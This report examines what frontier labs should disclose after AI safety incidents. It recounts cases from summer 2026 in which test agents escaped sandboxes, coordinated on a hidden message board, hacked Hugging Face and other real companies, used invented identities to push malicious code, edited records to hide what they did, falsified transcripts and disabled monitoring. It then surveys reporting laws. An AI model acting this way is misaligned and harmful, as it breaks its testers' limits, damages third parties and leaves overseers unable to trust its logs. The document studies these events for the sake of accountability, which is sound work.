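# What a frontier lab's public disclosure of an AI safety incident should contain

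## What is an AI safety incident, and what happened in the summer of 2026?

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour causes harm or breaks limits set by the people responsible for the system. When one happens at a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic), the lab usually knows far more about it than anyone else, because it has the model, the logs and the staff who ran the system. Everyone else depends largely on the lab's public disclosure, a published account of the incident whose contents the lab chooses.

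Between July 16 and August 4, 2026, four organisations published such accounts. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a command line.) OpenAI then announced that its models were responsible. Anthropic searched its records and found that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations. Finally, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that agents in its tests had tried to slip malicious code into real software. All of these incidents began as tests, and none of the testers intended to attack a real target.

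### The basic terms

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Labs often run evaluations before releasing a model. The ones that went wrong in 2026 tested hacking with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides a piece of data, the flag, on a target machine and asks the model to break in and retrieve it.

Such a test normally runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model away from other systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that restrict what code a model can run and whether its actions can affect anything outside. Sandboxes differ in how isolated they are. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection but could fetch software packages through an internal service, while AISI deliberately gave its agents access to the open internet.

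Cyber safeguards are the filters that block a released model from hacking. Testers often switch them off because otherwise they would be measuring the filters as much as the model. A model tested with "safeguards off" still has other protections. In the tests behind Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the Claude models ran without the usual filters and monitoring but kept their safety training.

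Investigators work mainly from transcripts. A transcript records one model run, including the model's actions and the replies it received. It often includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Anthropic cautions in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that models do not always write down everything they are thinking. Agents can also tamper with the record of their actions. METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face attack, found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it assessed (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its own graders and monitors see.

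A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In practice people also use the term for events that caused small losses. METR (2026) applied it to two attacks on its own systems, although in one of them the attackers stole a key and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits for AI models. Outside attackers were behind both, so neither was an AI safety incident. An event can also be both a near miss and an incident. In AISI's tests, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project, and a maintainer rejected it. This was a near miss because no harm followed, and an incident because the agent had gone well beyond what its testers authorized. A lab that took "near miss" to mean "not an incident" could leave some of its most informative cases undisclosed.

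Limits are the harder part of the definition, because testers often leave them unstated. Anthropic's prompts did not restrict where Claude could look for the flag. AISI had not specifically told its agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people. AISI's *Incident Report* says it was not clear before the incident that models with alignment training needed such instructions. A definition that counted only written rules would exclude much of what happened that summer.

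Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) uses a better test, defining "unsanctioned" actions as ones that went beyond the intended scope of the evaluation. But only the tester can report what they intended, so a disclosure that calls an action out of scope also has to state what the scope was and how much of it the tester had told the model.

### Four documents and five readers

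A lab may write four different documents about one incident.

A notice to an affected party is a direct, private message to a person or organisation whose systems, data or safety the incident affected. It describes that party's own exposure. Anthropic sent such notices to three organisations on July 27, before it published anything.

A report to a regulator usually takes a form prescribed by law, and outsiders may never see it. Of the four initial statements from summer 2026, only Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a report to a public authority, in this case law enforcement.

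A first public statement is a preliminary report, so it should keep to facts the lab has established. OpenAI (2026) used the words "preliminary findings" on July 21 and added two dated updates to the same page the following week.

A full technical report is the final report, and contains the causes, analysis and any corrections the investigation made necessary. OpenAI published its report, which is more than thirty pages long, five weeks after its first statement.

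A document's title is a poor guide to which of these it is. AISI used "incident report" for both a blog post for general readers and the technical paper behind it. Anthropic's first statement contains much analysis of why the models acted as they did, which belongs in a final report, and Anthropic later revised some of that analysis.

Five groups of people read these documents, and each has a decision to make:

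- Affected parties must decide what to shut down, replace or check on their own systems, and which of their own users to warn.
- Defenders, the people who protect other organisations' networks, must decide which flaws to fix and which traces of intrusion to look for.
- Other labs must decide whether the same thing could happen, or already has happened, in their own tests.
- Regulators must decide whether to investigate and whether the existing rules are adequate.
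- Members of the public must decide how far to trust the lab and its products, and what to ask of their governments.

OpenAI's public disclosure on July 21 let other labs decide whether to check their own tests. On July 23, Anthropic began searching its transcripts for signs that Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been closed off from it, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had identified three incidents. It at first managed to reach two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. If OpenAI had written only to Hugging Face and the maker of the flawed software, Anthropic would not have had this prompt to search.

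### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 tasks in which a model must find a way to exploit a piece of software. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of them. The agents were supposed to work alone, in sandboxes whose only outside connection was to a store of software packages. The store ran on Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted internally.

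The trouble with the package store began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another there. By May 26, some had found a way through it to the internet. In late June, agents obtained administrator rights over the store, and on July 4 the volume of their activity knocked it out of service. OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it had identified and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. The next day, agents set up a new message board inside the store and got back onto the internet, partly by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

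What followed took five days. On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public web and posted them on the board. By July 11 agents were running commands on Hugging Face servers, using stolen credentials and further unknown flaws in Hugging Face's own software. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold in a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. The last of this activity was on July 13.

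According to METR, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. On the afternoon of July 11, roughly 60% of the agents' posts concerned the attack. These figures are estimates because METR's small team delegated much of the reading of over a thousand very long transcripts to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from its data. The order of magnitude still seems reliable, since the raw messages were available to count.

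Hugging Face instead counted the individual operations on its side of the break-in. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its forensic timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13. Fortune (2026) reported that most of them failed. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the timeline, told the magazine that the agent had run every destructive cloud command only as a simulation.

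Hugging Face suffered the most damage. Agents executed code on 41 of its production servers and took credentials for its cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. They accessed limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered one private repository, but the change never reached a release. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets its users download.

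The first statements omitted losses to other people. Agents downloaded a private file of test material from a Hugging Face user's account and republished other private data, some of it encrypted, in public datasets. They also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. In its July 28 update, OpenAI said its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services during the attack. The agents used two of the accounts to relay or store material and only read from the other two.

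By July 19, OpenAI's agents also had administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters and had reached credentials for its cloud systems. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products.

Two models took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. An internal research model carried out most of it. OpenAI had trained that model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, and never meant to release it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale but was running in a test configuration with reduced safeguards. Sol's agents ran code on one Hugging Face server and copied some private data into a public dataset. A third, unreleased model was active on July 19, but only inside OpenAI's network.

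Several protections were missing. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that stop customers from using its models to hack. The agents also ran without the production system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they go ahead. OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations either.

OpenAI states that its monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is based on a test of the late-August version, which OpenAI had by then improved at detecting the same kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. The test therefore doesn't show how well the July version would have done.

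### Anthropic and its evaluation partner

Anthropic's cases were smaller, and no agent had to break out of its test environment. They arose in capture-the-flag exercises that an outside company, Irregular, had built for Anthropic. According to its prompts, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open without either company knowing. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that released versions have. Each run consisted of about 10 to 34 hours of active work by one instance of Claude acting alone.

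In the first of the three incidents that Anthropic reported on July 30, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the simulated company, found the real one and attacked it. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found. In its September assessment, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It had not mentioned the deletion in July, though the deletion may matter more to the affected company than the number of rows.

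In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude obtained credentials belonging to the company, which had never been a target, and used them to enter more of its systems, including a database.

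An internal research model caused the third incident. When it could not reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 internet addresses and used well-known methods to break into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

A fourth incident, from January 2026, surfaced in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's first search had missed the transcripts. The discovery brought the total to four incidents, four models and seven runs. Anthropic has not named the organisations in its public accounts.

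The ratio of seven runs to the 141,006 that Anthropic had reviewed by the end of July is almost useless for judging risk, because the larger number covers every run in which Claude could have had internet access, whatever the task, and the search did not catch everything. The wider search that followed is stronger evidence. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further case of similar or worse severity, which does not rule out milder ones.

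Anthropic also tested its protections afterward and found that the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. Like OpenAI's claim about monitoring, this is a self-assessment. It supports the fairly narrow conclusion that ordinary customers were better protected than the third parties whose systems the test models reached.

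### The UK AI Security Institute

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's announcement, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving a research system. AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks for hacking exercises) using seven models in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

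The most serious sequence was an attempted supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that other people will install. The agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press a real maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files directly to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

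None of the serious attempts succeeded. AISI found no real-world harm, though it acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow, because alert people, rather than a technical barrier, stopped the attempts.

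AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. No agent escaped from a sandbox, and a stronger sandbox would not have helped, because the testers had allowed internet access on purpose.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 combined runs. These counts are not reliable measures of how often the models misbehave. The runs were not independent, because agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem unsolvable within its intended scope, although AISI saw similar behaviour in runs with sound instructions.

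The three cases also can't be ranked by their published numbers, because the units differ. Hugging Face's 17,600 actions are single operations recovered from logs. AISI's 19 are distinct steps beyond the scope of the test, which analysts and software identified from the full set of runs, and most belong to one sustained effort by one agent. Anthropic counts incidents and runs. Comparing raw counts of actions would make the Hugging Face attack look nearly a thousand times larger than AISI's case, only because the two define an action differently. A disclosure that gives a number needs to define what is being counted.

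### What each organisation published

Hugging Face followed its first statement with a timeline, published on July 27 according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison linked to the timeline and to JFrog's statement on the flaws in its product. Willison (2026) called the timeline "extremely detailed" in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. In early August, OpenAI gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, and Willison (2026) used it to compile a day-by-day chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. AISI published a technical paper with its blog post, and Willison (2026) quotes the paper in *Incident Report*.

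The last group of publications appeared on October 23. AISI (2026) examined what part alignment failures had played in its July incident and summarised a longer study by its own researchers. That study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), re-created the original test in simulation. Anthropic published its separate assessment of the AISI case the same day. A full account needed contributions from both organisations because AISI had run the tests and found the problem, but the model was Anthropic's.

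Some of these documents don't fit neatly into any of the four kinds. METR's investigation is a technical report by outsiders, and the later alignment studies are about the models' behaviour more than the events. The table leaves out private notices and reports to regulators because nobody published them.

| Date (2026) | Publisher | Content | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | The intrusion, with the attacking model still unknown | First public statement |
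| July 21, updated July 28 and 29 | OpenAI | Its models' role; preliminary findings | First public statement |
| July 27 | Hugging Face | Timeline of about 17,600 actions | Full technical report |
| By July 28 | JFrog | Flaws in its package software | Software maker's statement |
| July 30 | Anthropic | Three incidents in Irregular's evaluations | First public statement, with some analysis of causes |
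| August 4 | AISI | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | First public statement |
| August 4 | AISI | Technical paper on the same incident | Full technical report |
| Early August | OpenAI | Conference talk with a chronology | Interim technical account |
| August 26 | OpenAI | Findings and planned changes | Summary of the full report |
| August 26 | OpenAI | Events, causes and response in detail | Full technical report |
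| August 26 | METR, with Redwood Research | The agents' behaviour and reasoning | Independent technical report |
| September 9 | Anthropic | Four incidents, including the one from January | Full technical report on model behaviour |
| October 23 | AISI | The part that alignment failures played in its incident | Summary of a follow-up study |
| October 23 | Järviniemi and colleagues | Simulated replications of the AISI test | Follow-up technical report |
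| October 23 | Anthropic | Mythos 5's conduct in the AISI test | Follow-up technical report |

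## What does the law require a lab to report, and to whom?

In December 2026, no law clearly required OpenAI or Anthropic to tell the public about the incidents of the previous summer. AI laws call for private reports to governments, and the American definition of a reportable incident probably leaves out most of what happened. Older data breach laws sometimes require a public statement, but they place the duty mainly on the organisation whose data leaked. So if a lab's agents break into a company, the company may have to report the breach while the lab does not.

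### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

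The full text, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, counts any of four things as a critical safety incident:

- **Model weights.** Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its outputs), or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe.** Harm results from the materialization of a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
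- **Loss of control.** A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Deception.** A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The report can be very short. The state's form must have fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers may amend a report when they learn more. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

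Earlier versions of the law were stricter. SB 1047, the predecessor that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 was also weakened late in the process. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the concessions to opponents, which included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million and restricting some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. The second change matters most here because hardly any incident in summer 2026 caused the kind of harm the law now requires.

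### Testing the summer's incidents against the definition

The model-weights and loss-of-control clauses do not apply because nobody died or suffered a reported injury in any of the three cases. The catastrophe clause does not apply either, because the losses were far below the $1 billion threshold. The agents' conduct does match part of the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

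That leaves the deception clause. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied it to the Hugging Face attack in July, before the technical reports came out, and found every element open to doubt.

They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the public did not yet know if the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August reports help only a little. The agents tampered with some transcripts, which looks like deception, but OpenAI found no effect on the logs its graders and monitors see. The agents certainly got around a control when they left the sandbox, but they did so partly by exploiting a software flaw, and it is a stretch to call that a deceptive technique against the developer.

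Commentators disagree about whether SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies to OpenAI's incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading. The exclusion covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls, but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking of assigned targets. The argument for applying the exclusion is even weaker for the events of May, when agents in training runs first found a way to the internet, because a training run is not an evaluation.

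The hardest element to satisfy is "materially increased catastrophic risk". One could argue that hundreds of agents coordinating an attack on a real company demonstrate such an increase. Arnold and Llerena reply that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and that an incident with limited monetary harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. On balance, the law probably did not require OpenAI to report, though a lawyer could defend the opposite answer.

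Even if the clause applied, the deadline would be uncertain, because the 15 days run from discovery of the incident. If OpenAI discovered it on July 4, when agents knocked the package store out of service, the deadline was July 19. If OpenAI discovered it only when it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models, a finding it announced on July 21, the deadline was in early August.

Anthropic's incidents are easier to classify because the deception clause doesn't fit them. The internet connection was open by mistake, so Claude didn't have to subvert any controls to reach real companies, and its victims were third parties.

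The AISI case contains the clearest deception of the three. An agent invented identities and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. But it deceived members of the public during an AISI test, and the clause covers only a model deceiving its own developer to subvert that developer's controls. Deceiving a government tester in the same way would not create a reporting duty for anyone either. AISI is not a developer and has no duty to report under SB 53.

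A later finding may fit the clause better than anything from the summer. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes an October report by OpenAI that agents deployed in the company's own operations had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Deciding whether the clause applies would still require knowing whether the agents used deception and whether the episode demonstrated increased catastrophic risk.

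Under the current test, a lab may need a full investigation just to learn whether it has to file a four-item form. Arnold and Llerena would replace it with a broader test, under which labs would report any event that is unexpected, indicates advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or exposes failures of safety and security. All three of the summer's cases would qualify.

By September, the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had come to agree with part of this view. In July he had told KQED that he still thought the law was strong, but Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that he considers its failure to cover the OpenAI attack a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

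### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definition of a critical safety incident and its four-item form but sets a different deadline. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

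Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes how legislators won the "reasonable belief" wording from Governor Kathy Hochul, who had proposed California's 15-day deadline. The wording removes an incentive to delay reaching a conclusion. But the definition is still narrow, so a New York lab would have less time than a California lab to report the same small set of events. Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which according to Arnold and Llerena also uses California's definition.

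European law asks for more. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine these providers in August 2026. (A separate duty in Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring.) The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

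- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic signed, sets out the details. Once a lab learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the lab's response. The lab then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report, due within 60 days of resolution, adds an analysis of root causes, including which safeguards failed, and any related patterns,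 such as near misses.

The five-day category explicitly includes cyberattacks, so it fits the Hugging Face attack much better than anything in SB 53. Even so, the Act may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Its definition requires one of the listed harms, and stolen credentials and copied code may not amount to "serious harm to property". The duty also applies to models on the EU market, but an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

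### Breach-notification and securities law

Laws on data breaches are older and much more precise about what a notification must contain. Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that controls personal data must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If it doesn't yet have all the information, it may supply the rest in phases. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people affected, in plain language, when the risk to them is high.

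Every US state has a data-breach notification law. California's gives businesses 30 days to write to affected residents and prescribes the letter's headings: "What Happened", "What Information Was Involved", "What We Are Doing", "What You Can Do" and "For More Information". No AI law requires a comparable notice to people harmed by a model.

Listed companies in the United States must also disclose material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those important to investors, in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K gives a company four business days to do so after it decides that an incident is material. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. It may leave out technical detail about its systems, vulnerabilities or planned response if publishing it would impede the response.

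The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing, has the most developed sequence of incident reports. An organisation must send a warning within 24 hours, a first assessment within 72 hours and a final report a month after that.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Required contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour case | Date; why it qualifies; short description; whether it involved internal use |
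| RAISE Act (New York), from January 1, 2027 | Same definition as SB 53 | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour case | Same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, then updates every 4 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Dates; harm and victims; chain of events; model; response; later, root causes and related near misses |
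| GDPR, Article 33 | Personal data breach, unless unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours from awareness, where feasible | Data protection regulator | Nature and approximate scale; contact point; likely consequences; measures taken |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Personal data breach with high risk to people | Without undue delay | The people concerned | Nature in plain language; contact point; likely consequences; measures taken |
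| California breach law | Unauthorized acquisition of unencrypted personal information | 30 days from discovery | Affected residents; Attorney General if more than 500 | The five prescribed headings |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Material cybersecurity incident | Four business days from finding it material | The public, through an SEC filing | Nature, scope, timing and material impact |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Significant incident at a covered organisation | 24 hours; 72 hours; one month after the 72-hour report | National response team or authority; service users where appropriate | Suspected malice and cross-border effects; then severity and impact; then root cause and remedies |

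Under these rules, the organisation that suffers a breach is the one that reports it. Hugging Face found that the attackers had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If those datasets held personal data, any duty to notify fell on Hugging Face or its customers. SEC rules would similarly require a listed lab to assess an intrusion into its own systems, like the one on July 19, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An attack by the lab's agents on someone else's systems counts under Item 1.05 only if it also endangers the lab's own systems or information.

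A victim's reporting deadline can also depend on when the lab tells it about the breach. At least two of the companies that Claude broke into hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. The GDPR reporting period starts when an organisation becomes aware of a breach, so Anthropic's call would have started it for any of these companies that the regulation covers. If the lab is slow to tell a victim, the victim's customers also find out later.

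### Does any law require a public statement?

Of these rules, only the SEC's normally leads to publication, and it applies only to companies that report to the SEC. Others require or allow publication in particular circumstances. Article 34 of the GDPR requires a public announcement, or an equally effective measure, when contacting each affected person would take disproportionate effort. For very large breaches, California allows a company to post a notice on its website and notify statewide media instead of sending letters. Under NIS2, authorities may inform the public themselves, or order the organisation to do so, when this is in the public interest.

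SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require labs to disclose incidents publicly, and both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized, aggregated incident information every year from January 1, 2027, and New York's office must do the same from 2028. These annual summaries may show how many incidents labs reported, but not which labs had them or what the models did.

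SB 53 prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A voluntary disclosure that played down a serious incident could therefore break the law even if the lab never had to report the incident.

### Evidence on notification, and penalties for playing a breach down

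The best-known test of breach-notification laws is *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011). It compares identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009 across US states, which adopted the laws at different times, and controls for fixed differences between states and for nationwide trends. Adopting a law reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

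The effect is modest, and the data are consumer complaints, which miss victims who never complained. A notification law could also prompt more victims to complain, which would make the true reduction larger than the estimate. Applying the result to AI takes some care because the study measured harm to consumers who could freeze their credit or change a password, though parties affected by an AI incident can take similar steps, such as replacing stolen credentials. The study did not measure the benefit to other companies that check their own systems after reading about a breach. Anthropic's search in July is a single, striking example of that benefit.

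There is better evidence on what happens to companies that minimise. In October 2024 the SEC settled with four technology companies over their statements about a hacking campaign that had spread through software made by SolarWinds. The companies neither admitted nor denied the findings:

- Unisys paid $4 million. It had described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which gigabytes of data had left its systems.
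- Avaya paid $1 million. It had told investors that hackers accessed a limited number of emails, when it knew they had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage.
- Check Point paid $995,000 for describing intrusions in generic terms.
- Mimecast paid $990,000 for leaving out what kind of code the hackers took and how many encrypted credentials they accessed.

In each case the SEC compared the company's statement with what the company knew at the time. That is different from faulting an early account that is wrong because the investigation has barely started. Enforcement has become less certain since then. Two of the SEC's five commissioners dissented from the settlements, arguing that the agency was penalising companies for omitting immaterial details, and in November 2025 the SEC dropped its separate case against SolarWinds.

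Uber paid far more for hiding a breach altogether. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for finding flaws, and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. It said nothing publicly for a year, while the FTC was investigating an earlier breach. In 2018 Uber settled with all 50 states and the District of Columbia for $148 million. A jury later convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation.

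### Does candour invite lawsuits?

A lab's lawyers can reasonably object that a detailed account gives plaintiffs much of their case. Concealment may be dangerous, but a lab can stay quiet when the law doesn't require it to speak.

California's suit against OpenAI gives this some support. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", partly because OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping. OpenAI had described that earlier activity in its August report. According to Boone, Bonta also cites the October disclosure about disabled monitoring and a November research paper in which OpenAI found that more capable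 models are harder to supervise.

The state wants binding orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major lab has identified. KQED reported in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that other developers' silence did not mean they had none. Any labs that had failures and kept quiet have so far avoided this kind of attention.

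Fear of lawsuits also affects how companies investigate. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer to obtain legal advice, and a related doctrine protects documents prepared for litigation. So after a breach, companies often have outside lawyers hire the technical investigators. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty people involved in such work, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a report, or to leave out recommendations, and restricted who could see the findings. A company that follows this advice may lack the document it needs to disclose the incident honestly or fix the problem.

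Privilege protects less than this practice suggests. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that privilege covers communications but not the underlying facts. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a breach report that its lawyers had commissioned, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons. The interviews suggest that companies responded to such rulings by writing down even less.

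Saying less did not protect OpenAI either. The complaint alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Only 27 of those incidents were public, according to Xinhua's report on the filing. The state presents the difference as evidence of poor transparency. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and heavily redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. These allegations are untested, and outsiders don't know whether the two numbers are based on the same definition of losing control. But once an investigator has the larger number, the smaller one looks like concealment unless the lab has explained which incidents it left out and why.

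Much of the deception claim concerns OpenAI's earlier assurances that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. A lab can reduce the risk of such a claim by promising less, without disclosing less about its incidents.

The objection justifies keeping two sets of documents, but not leaving the facts unwritten. Lawyers can assess liability in confidence while technical staff or an outside evaluator write a factual account meant for publication from the start, as METR did in August. Candid labs will still be at a disadvantage as long as reporting is voluntary because, as Arnold and Llerena also argue, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. A wider duty to report would reduce that disadvantage, as would legal protection for the reports, which aviation and medicine have to some degree. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records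 requests but doesn't bar their use as evidence in court.

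## What do aviation and medicine put in their incident reports?

Aviation protects its accident reports by separating investigation from blame. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the worldwide rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. Under the current edition, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), the "sole objective" of an investigation is to prevent accidents. Investigators still look for causes, but ICAO defines a cause as something that led to the accident and says that identifying it does not imply fault or legal liability.

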